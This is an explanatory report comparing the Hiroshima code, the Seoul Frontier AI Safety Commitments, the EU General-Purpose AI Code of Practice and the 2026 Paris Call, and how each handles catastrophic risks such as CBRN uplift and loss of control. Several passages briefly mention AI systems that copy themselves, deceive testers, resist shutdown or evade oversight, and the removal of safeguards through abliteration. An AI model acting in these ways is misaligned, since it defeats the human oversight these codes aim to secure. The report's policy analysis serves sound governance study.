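# How international codes of conduct for advanced AI developers treat catastrophic risk

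## What are the codes, and what counts as a catastrophic risk?

International codes of conduct for advanced AI developers are written sets of promises or expected practices that developers choose to join. Since 2023, governments have issued or brokered four main ones for the most capable AI systems: the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct (2023), the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul (2024), the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (2026). Only two have "code" in their titles, but all four describe how developers that join should find and limit the dangers of their own systems.

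One of those dangers is catastrophic risk, the chance of very large, hard-to-reverse harm, such as mass deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure. All four codes address it in some form, but they use different terms that cover different sets of harms.

### The four codes

The first code was the Hiroshima code, from the Group of Seven (G7), which consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The G7 leaders issued a joint statement on 30 October 2023, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the code among the attachments in *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023). The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" and has no legal force. Its eleven actions range from testing systems before release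 to watermarking AI-made content, and the risks it lists range from weapons to discrimination. Universities, civil society groups and public bodies may endorse the code, as well as companies.

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen companies had agreed to a much narrower text. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces it in full in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments are also voluntary, and only developers sign them. The first group included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks. The framework must include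 thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, set in advance, at which the company must add safeguards or stop.

The EU's code followed on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. Any provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many kinds of task, may sign. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all such providers. The third and last chapter, on safety and security, is the one that deals with catastrophic risk, and it concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

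The newest of the four is the Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. By then AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into outside organisations' systems, and BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, cites those attacks as part of the background. States, companies and civil society groups can all join. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits one company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Canadian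 page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, which probably explains the extra states but not the missing company.

The discrepancy matters less than who is missing from the signatories. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion. The declaration is non-binding, as *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* (Global News) points out, but some of its wording is strong. Signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

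The EU code belongs with the other three because signing it is voluntary, although it alone is tied to a statute. The duties come from the AI Act, and a company that doesn't sign the code must still meet them, but it may prove its compliance in another way. xAI is in this position on transparency and copyright. According to the European Commission, signing brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The code is also international. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the AI, Data & Analytics Network, explains that it applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they have their offices. Since few large developers are willing to give up the European market, this covers most of the industry outside China.

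### Soft law

Lawyers call codes like these soft law, meaning international rules or promises that guide behaviour without being legally binding. The usual alternative is a treaty. Treaties take years to negotiate, national parliaments then have to ratify them, and amending one can mean repeating much of the process. Normally only states and international organisations can be parties to a treaty, whereas a company can sign a voluntary code directly.

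The wording of the Hiroshima code shows fairly clearly why governments chose this approach. The G7 meant the code as a stopgap for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It calls the code a "living document" and promises to review it to keep up with a fast-changing technology. The code also lets each jurisdiction apply the actions in its own way, which made agreement easier among governments with different views on regulation. At the time, the EU was finishing a comprehensive law and the United States had nothing comparable.

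The Seoul text has a similar provision to keep it from becoming outdated. Because the science is still developing, companies may change how they meet their commitments if they publish the changes and their reasons. This is sensible if nobody in 2024 knew how to measure, for example, whether a model could help build a weapon. It also means that a company can openly loosen its own rules without breaking its promise.

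Critics doubt that developers will keep such promises when doing so becomes expensive. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to anything in the Paris Call, but said it would fail without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards in the AI industry had failed before. Defenders of soft law can reply that the realistic alternative in 2023 was no agreement, and that the EU code shows how a voluntary text can rely on a binding one. Both sides' claims depend on what developers have done since they signed.

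### The words for risk

The codes apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The Seoul companies defined these as models or systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. This threshold rises as the technology improves, so a system that was at the frontier in May 2024 would not qualify today. The AI Act instead uses a legal category, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs to it once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). That number does not change automatically when better models appear. The G7 referred to "advanced AI systems" and set no test.

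The word "catastrophic" does not appear in the Hiroshima, Seoul or Paris texts. The nearest equivalent in the Seoul commitments is "severe risk", which they use without definition for the dangers that a developer must keep below its thresholds. Each company decides when a severe risk would become intolerable, with input from its home government where appropriate. At the same summit, 27 nations issued a separate statement. The UK government's announcement of that statement used help in building biological and chemical weapons as its example, which suggests what the governments had in mind.

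"Systemic risk" is the EU's legal term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and it covers more than catastrophe. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, explains that signatories to the safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU meaning does not carry over to the Hiroshima code, which uses "systemic" without defining it, or to the Paris Call, where "cascading systemic risks" seems to mean failures that spread from one system or country to the next.

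CSET's list includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or hazards, and loss of control. The worry about AI and CBRN is mostly that a model could give a small group knowledge that until now only states or trained specialists have had. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The Paris Call connects it with growing autonomy and with "model misalignment", where a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The Hiroshima and Seoul texts do not use the phrase "loss of control", although the G7 did tell developers to watch for models that copy themselves or train other models.

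Present harms are those already occurring, such as discrimination, privacy violations, disinformation and fraud. A harm can be both present and catastrophic, because "present" refers to timing and "catastrophic" to size. An AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals, for example, would be both on the day it happened. In practice, though, people use "present harms" for damage that affects individuals or groups one case at a time and that someone can still put right.

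Three cases show how the terms differ. In the first, a small group with little training uses a frontier model to design, grow and release a pathogen, causing a pandemic. This is catastrophic under any definition, since it could kill millions of people and nobody could undo it. It is a severe risk in the Seoul sense because the governments gave help with biological weapons as an example. It is also a systemic risk under the EU code, which requires every signatory to the safety chapter to assess four risks, including CBRN threats.

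Suppose a foreign government uses a model to hold millions of deceptive conversations with voters, each tailored to the voter's fears. The EU code covers this under harmful manipulation, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists harm to democratic processes among its examples of systemic risk. But the harm need not be catastrophic, because nobody has died, a court may annul the result, and the next election may reverse it. It would be catastrophic if the stolen election led to civil war. Whether it counts as severe under the Seoul commitments depends on the company, since each developer decides which risks its thresholds address.

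The last case is an employer that screens job applicants with an AI tool that marks down women. This present harm is serious for the women who lose work, but the employer can withdraw the tool and compensate them. The Hiroshima code covers it, because the G7's list includes harmful bias and discrimination. The EU's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) does not cover the tool itself, because the chapter applies to providers of the underlying models and not to the AI systems that others build on them. But if the bias came from one model that thousands of employers relied on, it could arguably be treated as a systemic risk to fundamental rights.

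| Code | Date | Issuer | Who joins | Word for the gravest risks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders | Companies, universities, civil society groups, public bodies | No fixed term; "systemic risks" appears without a definition | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 21 May 2024 | Governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea, with the companies | AI developers | "Severe risks" | None |
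| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | European Commission; independent experts wrote the text | Providers of general-purpose AI models | "Systemic risk" | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with the binding AI Act |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | France, with the other signatories | States, companies, civil society groups | No fixed term; "serious harm" and "cascading systemic risks" both appear | None |

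## What does the G7 Hiroshima code ask developers to do about catastrophic risk?

The Hiroshima code is eight pages long, and nearly all of its direct references to catastrophic risk are in one list, under the first of its eleven actions. The G7 asks developers to attend to these risks when they test their systems. The code does not specify what level of risk is unacceptable, or what a developer should do if it cannot make a dangerous system safe.

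### The eleven actions

The first six actions concern the safety of the systems themselves. Developers should identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life (Action 1) and keep looking for vulnerabilities and misuse after release (Action 2). They should report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do (Action 3), share information about risks and incidents (Action 4), adopt and disclose risk management policies (Action 5), and protect their systems against theft and intrusion (Action 6). The other five deal with marking AI-made content, safety research, global problems such as climate change, technical standards, and protecting personal data and intellectual property.

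Action 8, on safety research, has less to do with catastrophe than its title suggests. The G7 asks developers to study "societal, safety and security risks", but its examples concern democratic values, human rights, children, privacy, intellectual property, bias and disinformation. Action 8 does not mention weapons or control over AI systems.

### Seven risks to test for

Under Action 1, developers should test their systems in secure environments at several checkpoints, especially before release. Both their own staff and independent outsiders should do the testing. The G7 names red-teaming as one method, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers should also keep records of their data and decisions so that they can trace a fault to its source. When designing the tests, they "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate", and the code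 then lists seven items.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons come first on the code's list of risks. The code refers to the ways a system can "lower barriers to entry" at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. It mentions non-state actors in particular, but the word "including" means that help to a government's weapons programme counts too. The code doesn't specify how much a system must lower the barrier to count as a risk. A good textbook also lowers it a little, so each developer has to decide when a model lowers it enough to matter.

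The item on offensive cyber capabilities covers finding weaknesses in software, exploiting them and using them in operations. The G7 adds that such capabilities also have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to include in a system". This is reasonable because a company has to find the weaknesses in its own software before it can fix them. But this is the only item on the list for which the G7 gives a reason to keep the dangerous capability, and the G7 doesn't say how to weigh the benefit to defenders against the help to attackers.

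Risks to health and safety include those that arise when systems use tools or interact with one another. The G7's examples are the capacity to control physical systems and to interfere with critical infrastructure. The harm could range from a faulty medical device injuring one patient to a regional blackout, so only part of the item concerns catastrophe.

One line then refers to models that copy themselves or train other models. The G7 does not explain the danger, but the usual argument is that switching off a model does not stop copies it has made on computers outside its developer's control. A model that trains others could also pass on its faults, or produce a more capable successor that nobody has checked. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* led with this line, alongside biological weapons, and likened the code's examples to science-fiction doomsday scenarios.

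This line is also the only one in the list that touches on loss of control. It leaves out models that deceive their testers, resist shutdown or pursue aims their developers did not intend, and a model could do all of these without copying itself. The code contains no instruction to test for these behaviors, although a broad reading of other phrases could include them, since Action 1 covers risks "whether accidental or intentional" and Action 4 mentions unintended dangerous capabilities.

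Two items mainly describe present harms. One covers bias, discrimination and breaches of the law, including privacy law, and the other threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation.

The last item on the list is the risk that one event sets off a "chain reaction" with considerable negative effects on "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". A "domain activity" is presumably a field such as banking or health care. Unlike the other items, this one describes how the harm spreads and how far, but not what causes it. The G7 then asks developers to reduce all the listed risks, "in particular systemic risks". The code never defines that term, and the chain-reaction item is the closest it comes to a definition.

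The clause describes catastrophe poorly. "Considerable" sets no clear threshold, so a failure that stopped card payments across a city for an afternoon might qualify, even if nobody died. "Up to" sets an upper limit where one would expect a minimum. Read literally, the clause covers an epidemic in one city better than a pandemic. The drafters can hardly have meant to exclude larger disasters, and a field such as banking is worldwide anyway, but "at least" would have been clearer.

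### How firm is the wording?

Under the code, developers promise to attend to the seven risks "as appropriate", and the G7 asks them to follow all eleven actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". The code usually uses "should" and uses "must" only once, in a sentence about states' human rights obligations.

Under the code's "commensurate" standard, a university with a small model can skip elaborate testing, but the standard also implies that a company whose model could help to kill millions should take the strongest measures available. However, the company itself estimates the risk, and every other duty depends on that estimate.

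The code comes closest to a prohibition in its preamble, before it lists any actions. It says organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism, encourage crime, weaken democratic values, do particular harm to people or groups, or create "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, and it calls all of this "not acceptable". Because the sentence covers development as well as deployment, a company could breach it with a model it never releases. But the G7 does not define "substantial" or rank the harms, which gives developers little help in deciding whether a risk is grave enough to abandon a project.

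The code sets no threshold or scale of severity, and it does not instruct developers to stop training or withhold a system. Action 3 comes closest, by asking developers to publish the results of red-teaming that assessed a system's fitness for "moving beyond the development stage". This assumes someone decides whether the system may go ahead, but the G7 does not say what would count as failing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group in the process's circle of supporting organisations, has tried to fill this gap. Its *Hiroshima AI Process* records that in June 2025 it urged the G7 leaders to set red lines against AI that violates human rights and to require the termination of systems that evade human control.

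### The more concrete duties

Actions 2, 3, 4 and 6 are firmer, mostly because they describe things a developer does and depend less on how dangerous it thinks its system is. Action 3, for example, calls for a public report with every significant new release, and anyone can check whether a company has published one. The report should include details of the company's safety and security evaluations, the system's limitations and the red-teaming results, and the company should keep it up to date.

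Action 2 asks developers to monitor their systems after release for incidents, misuse and emerging risks, and to act on what they find. The G7 also encourages them to keep records of reported incidents and to consider paying outsiders who discover flaws.

Under Action 4, the G7 asks developers to share information with one another and with governments, academics and civil society. Its examples include evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Sharing these could matter a good deal for catastrophic risk, because a capability that appears in one company's model will probably soon appear in its rivals'. However, the code also protects intellectual property, and *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct* (Mostyn, Kristensen and colleagues, 2023), a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, warns that companies sharing information will need to observe antitrust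 safeguards. Competitors that swap details of unreleased products can easily get into trouble with competition authorities.

Action 6 covers security, most importantly the security of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can try to strip out its safeguards. The code says developers should store the weights in a secure environment with limited access, review their defences regularly and run a programme to detect insider threats. That programme should be consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. This commercial benchmark may be too low for a model that a foreign intelligence service wants to steal, although the G7 also says that cybersecurity should suit the risks involved.

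### An example: a model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a company plans to release a model next month. Its testers find that people with no biology training can use the model to complete most of the steps of making a dangerous pathogen, while similar people without it fail.

The company knows this only because it tested for it. Action 1 gave it a reason to test and called for outside testers too, but the company chose those testers, the length of the trial and the number of participants. A less careful company could have asked the model a few dozen questions and found nothing.

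The company now has to decide whether the result is serious enough to act on. The phrase "lower barriers to entry" plainly applies, but the code sets no minimum reduction, so companies have set their own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites one developer's threshold, at which a model's instruction would "enable a non-subject matter expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". The testers in this example completed most of the steps but not all, so the model might fall below that threshold.

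Other developers have measured the danger differently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Anthropic and Google looked at help to non-experts, and that Google considered help to experts separately. OpenAI used a series of levels, from quicker access to public information to a model that could plan and carry out a whole attack without human intervention. The same test result could therefore lead to different decisions at different companies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that threshold phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right danger but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

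If the company decides to act, Action 1 calls for "appropriate mitigation" so that the model does not pose "unreasonable risks". The company could remove some biology from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or restrict access to vetted laboratories. The G7 does not prescribe any of these measures or specify how much danger may remain afterwards. Since the code calls for tests at several checkpoints, the company ought to test the model again with the safeguards in place, but it can decide whether to postpone the launch to do so.

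The best argument for holding the model back is that the preamble lists facilitating terrorism as unacceptable conduct, and a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen could do that. The company can reply that the model now refuses such requests, so releasing it in this form would not facilitate terrorism. Under Action 2, if users later get round the refusals, the company should take "appropriate action", which could mean a quick repair or a complete withdrawal.

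Action 4 covers dangerous capabilities, so the company should also share the finding with other developers and, "as appropriate", with public authorities. The G7 sets no deadline and names no authority. Action 3 calls for a public report only for significant releases, so if the company shelves the model, it need not publish anything, and the public may never learn that the model exists.

A model's weights remain dangerous even if the company never releases them, and Action 6 covers unreleased weights. But it aims to prevent unauthorised access and "unsanctioned release", so it does not forbid a company from choosing to publish its own weights for anyone to download.

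Two companies with the same test result could therefore both claim to have followed the code, even if one shelved its model and the other launched it with a filter on biology questions. A company that ran no biological tests on a frontier model would find it harder to make that claim.

### What lawyers make of it

The main complaint in published legal analyses is that the code is vague. Mostyn and colleagues wrote two days after it appeared that it did not conclusively define an "advanced AI system", and that it was unclear how the code would fit with binding rules such as the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025), the fullest academic analysis, suggests that the G7 kept its definition loose so that the code could adapt to new technology, but concludes that the code's lack of specificity limits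 its practical use.

Their remedies would help only partly with catastrophic risk. They want the G7 to list security risks explicitly, particularly systemic ones, but most of their examples are present harms: false outputs, deepfakes, copyright infringement, job losses, environmental damage, bias and loss of privacy. A more promising proposal would give the code something like a threshold. The G7 would sort systems by their potential for harm, perhaps borrowing the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and would set criteria for when a system needs certification.

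Habuka and Socol de la Osa also explain how a voluntary text can gain legal force indirectly. Companies can refer to it in contracts, courts can consider it when deciding who is liable for harm, and governments can copy it into their own rules. Japan has already built the related guiding principles into its national AI guidelines for business. In the biological example, a court deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care might well ask whether it had done the testing described in Action 1. This gives even the loosest phrases some weight, although a company would learn what they required only after the harm had occurred.

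### Changes since 2023

The G7 promised to update the code as necessary but appears not to have changed it. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications still publishes the 2023 wording in *Documents of Achievement*. The form on which companies report their compliance changed in 2026, partly to account for AI agents, but it still covers the same eleven actions, according to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026).

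The G7's *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), agreed in Paris on 29 May, lists malicious cyber activity and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities among the risks. It omits nuclear weapons and self-replication, which are both on the 2023 list, and commits ministers to a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks.

A statement from an online meeting on 20 October builds on the Hiroshima process and goes further than the code. 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, reports that it names unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, a term the code lacks, alongside misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* adds that the ministers agreed to consider common methods of assessing AI risks, which could eventually make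 "commensurate to the risks" less subjective.

But the statement does not amend the code, and France issued it alone, as chair of the meeting. The United States would not join the other six countries in a common text and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *США не підтримали ініціативу Франції щодо безпеки передового ШІ*, which relays reporting by Politico Europe. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that she would return to the negotiations in December.

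## What did companies promise at Seoul in 2024 and in the Paris Call of 2026?

Unlike the Hiroshima code, the commitments that companies made at Seoul in May 2024 include each company's promise to decide in advance how much risk is too much, and not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below that level. The Paris Call of November 2026 names more dangers and adds promises by governments, but it does not repeat the promise not to develop or deploy such models.

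### How the Seoul commitments work

The Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, centers on eight commitments grouped under three outcomes. Commitments I to V cover identifying, assessing and managing risk. Commitment VI makes companies accountable for doing so, and VII and VIII cover openness to governments and the public.

Commitments I to IV form a procedure. A company first assesses the risks of its model, considering what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work (I). It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and monitors how close the model is to them (II). It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or better protection for unreleased weights (III). It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continues developing or deploying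 the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold (IV). If safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under commitment V, companies keep investing in better ways to carry out these steps.

Suppose a company fears that its next model could let one person black out a region. It might set its threshold at the ability to break into a realistic replica of a grid operator's network without expert help. It tests the model on the replica every few weeks during training. Early versions fail at once, a later one gets most of the way, and the final version succeeds.

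The company can still continue the project after this result, because the threshold applies to the risk that remains after safeguards. It can train the model to refuse to help with such attacks, watch for suspicious accounts and sell full access only to vetted security firms. It then has to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, which is much harder to test than the original capability, because refusals that hold up against the company's own testers for a month may fail against thousands of attackers over a year. The company must stop only if it concludes that no combination of safeguards would be enough.

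The promise not to develop a model is weaker than the promise not to deploy one, because companies agreed to assess every frontier model before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". A company that tests just before launch may find that it should have stopped development months earlier, and by then the weights exist and someone could steal them.

### Who decides where the thresholds lie

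Each company sets its own thresholds. The commitments call for "input from trusted actors", including, as appropriate, the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, but that government has no veto. If the companies sought government input, Google would consult the US government, Zhipu.ai the Chinese government and G42 the Emirati government. The text includes no step for these governments to compare their advice.

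The thresholds should also be in line with international agreements that a company's home government has joined. The Biological Weapons Convention is an obvious candidate, but it bans weapons and is little help in deciding how much biological information a chatbot may provide.

Companies may define a threshold using a model's capabilities, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. They must explain how they chose the threshold and give specific examples of situations that would be intolerable. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached the threshold. This last condition is probably the most useful, because it rules out untestable thresholds such as "an unacceptable danger to society". The text does not specify whether outsiders should be able to make the assessment, or only the company.

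Different thresholds can put the more careful company at a disadvantage. If one developer treats the break-in at the replica grid as intolerable and its rival sets the threshold at a successful attack on several networks at once, the rival may release a similar model months earlier, and both would have kept their promises.

### Accountability and openness

Commitment VI requires companies to follow the first five and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to do so. It is the only commitment under the accountability heading, and the accountability it requires is internal. No outside body receives complaints or rules on whether a company has broken a promise.

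Under commitment VII, companies publish how they are carrying out the other commitments. They may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. The first exception is sensible, since a full account of how a model passed a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Under the second, the company itself weighs its secrets against the public benefit. It should still give trusted actors, such as its home government, more detail than it publishes.

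Under Commitment VIII, companies promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, judging the safety framework and checking that the company follows it. A company that involves no outsiders can keep this commitment by saying so. That disclosure would still be of some use to customers and legislators, who could compare it with what other developers allow.

The Seoul commitments set one deadline. Companies were to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025, and some did not publish in time.

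In a single sentence before the numbered commitments, the companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices. These include internal and external testing for "severe and novel threats", protecting unreleased weights, rewarding people who report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-made content. The list overlaps heavily with the eleven actions in the G7's Hiroshima code, so the Seoul signatories took on much of that code too.

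### The twenty Seoul signatories

Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

The UK government updated the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, a few days before the French summit. The four additions that MLex named (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai) brought the total to twenty companies, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, had not signed.

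No later code has brought American, Chinese and Emirati developers together in this way. The companies could agree partly because the text required so little of their governments. Each company made promises only for itself, and no state had to accept another state's judgement of what is safe.

### What governments added at Seoul

The companies' text doesn't define "severe", but ministers at the same summit gave examples. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of models able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying themselves without permission. This comes close to describing loss of control, although the ministers did not use the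 term.

The ministers also wanted to identify thresholds that governments would share, and planned to work on proposals with companies, researchers and civil society before the French summit. Shared thresholds would have addressed the problem of a careful company competing with a less careful rival, because both would have had to stop at the same point.

The February 2025 summit did not define red lines for AI, meaning thresholds that would call for international action. According to TVC News, governments and companies had agreed to define them there, but the summit "went the other way". Anthropic called it a "missed opportunity". The United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's declaration, which is separate from the Paris Call. A spokesperson for the prime minister said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The companies'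 own thresholds were therefore still the only ones in use under the Seoul commitments.

### What the Paris Call contains

The Paris Call lists the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments among the efforts it builds on, and it does not replace either. It has three parts, on evaluation, responsibility and early warning.

In the evaluation part of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), governments, researchers and developers promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing methods. The framework would focus particularly on dangerous misuse, "including in the cyber and CBRN domains", and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, including loss of control. The Paris Call addresses catastrophic risk more directly than anything in the companies' Seoul text. Government institutes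 work on testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the signatories also see a role for the network in making results comparable across countries.

Signatories of the declaration agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for shared material, which could include testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. A standard format would make it easier to tell whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's, which is hard now because each developer tests in its own way. However, the declaration does not define "non-sensitive". Findings about biological weapons or cyberattacks are among the most sensitive that a developer has, so the repository will probably contain the least about these dangers, which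 matter most.

The part on responsibility begins with a promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Compliance would cover a model's whole life, under the authorities' oversight and with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". How much this promise means depends on the country, because a company has nothing to comply with where no authority has set or recognised a standard.

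Frontier developers make some promises of their own in the full text that the Dutch government published. They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing practices. A company that now gives outsiders only a few days with a model could argue that this is its existing practice.

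Developers also promise to have emergency means of restricting, pausing or shutting down any model "within their control", even one still in training or used only by their own staff. The words "within their control" matter for companies that publish their models' weights, because a developer can switch off a model on its own computers but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

The wording on published weights is softer. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove safeguards, for example through abliteration (altering a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests). They want to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open models for research and safety. Several signatories publish open models, and Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing them, which may explain why the declaration contains no promise to withhold weights.

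In the Paris Call, developers also "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management, of monitoring new capabilities and of reporting lines that protect internal researchers. They commit to work on a governance structure with independent oversight. The Seoul companies had promised to assign roles and resources, but they had not agreed to oversight from outside the chain of command.

Governments recognise in the declaration that the law should clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders, both to protect the people affected and to give companies legal certainty. These aims could conflict. A rule that made developers pay for any catastrophe would give them legal certainty, but few would welcome it.

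The part on early warning calls rapid alert systems essential for preventing "cascading systemic risks", but it does not set one up. Signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm. Companies and governments could share this information among themselves or with each other. Signatories also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

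The declaration makes a firmer promise to whistleblowers. Governments commit to offer secure, confidential channels through which employees and others with reasonable grounds can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This promise could matter more than its place at the end of the declaration suggests, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that an unreleased model has failed a safety test.

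The published versions differ in one small way. The French and Dutch copies list verification, transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that urgently need results. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada leaves out verification, perhaps because it follows an earlier draft. None of the commitments includes a way to verify that signatories have kept their word.

### Who signed the Paris Call, and did Japan?

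The Canadian and Dutch lists of endorsing states, published a day apart, differ over Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which appear only on the Dutch list. Global News also counted Japan among the first endorsers. The difference is more likely to be a mistake than the result of new endorsements overnight.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) relays an Élysée communiqué on who attended the Paris meeting. Besides France, it lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch page names the same nine countries as signatories, which suggests that whoever wrote the page copied the list of participants.

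Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined the meeting online and named loss of control as a security challenge, but her government held back from the declaration, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). Her chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, told reporters the next day that Japan was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach. At the meeting, Takaichi had said that there could be various approaches, including different ways to handle oversight, and that she would urge countries to make effective use of the Hiroshima process. Japan did not object to the declaration's description of the danger, so its hesitation seems to have been about the remedy.

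The evidence that the UK and Sierra Leone signed is weaker. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes Andy Burnham joining the call and thanking Macron for his work on international cooperation, which shows that he took part but not that he signed. For Sierra Leone, the only evidence of a signature is the Dutch list. The safest count is the six states on the Canadian list: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.

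Ten companies signed, and Stanciuc lists the same ten as the Canadian page. Only five of them had also signed at Seoul.

| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both pledges | Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Seoul commitments only | 01.ai, Amazon, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, MiniMax, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |
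| Paris Call only | Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia |

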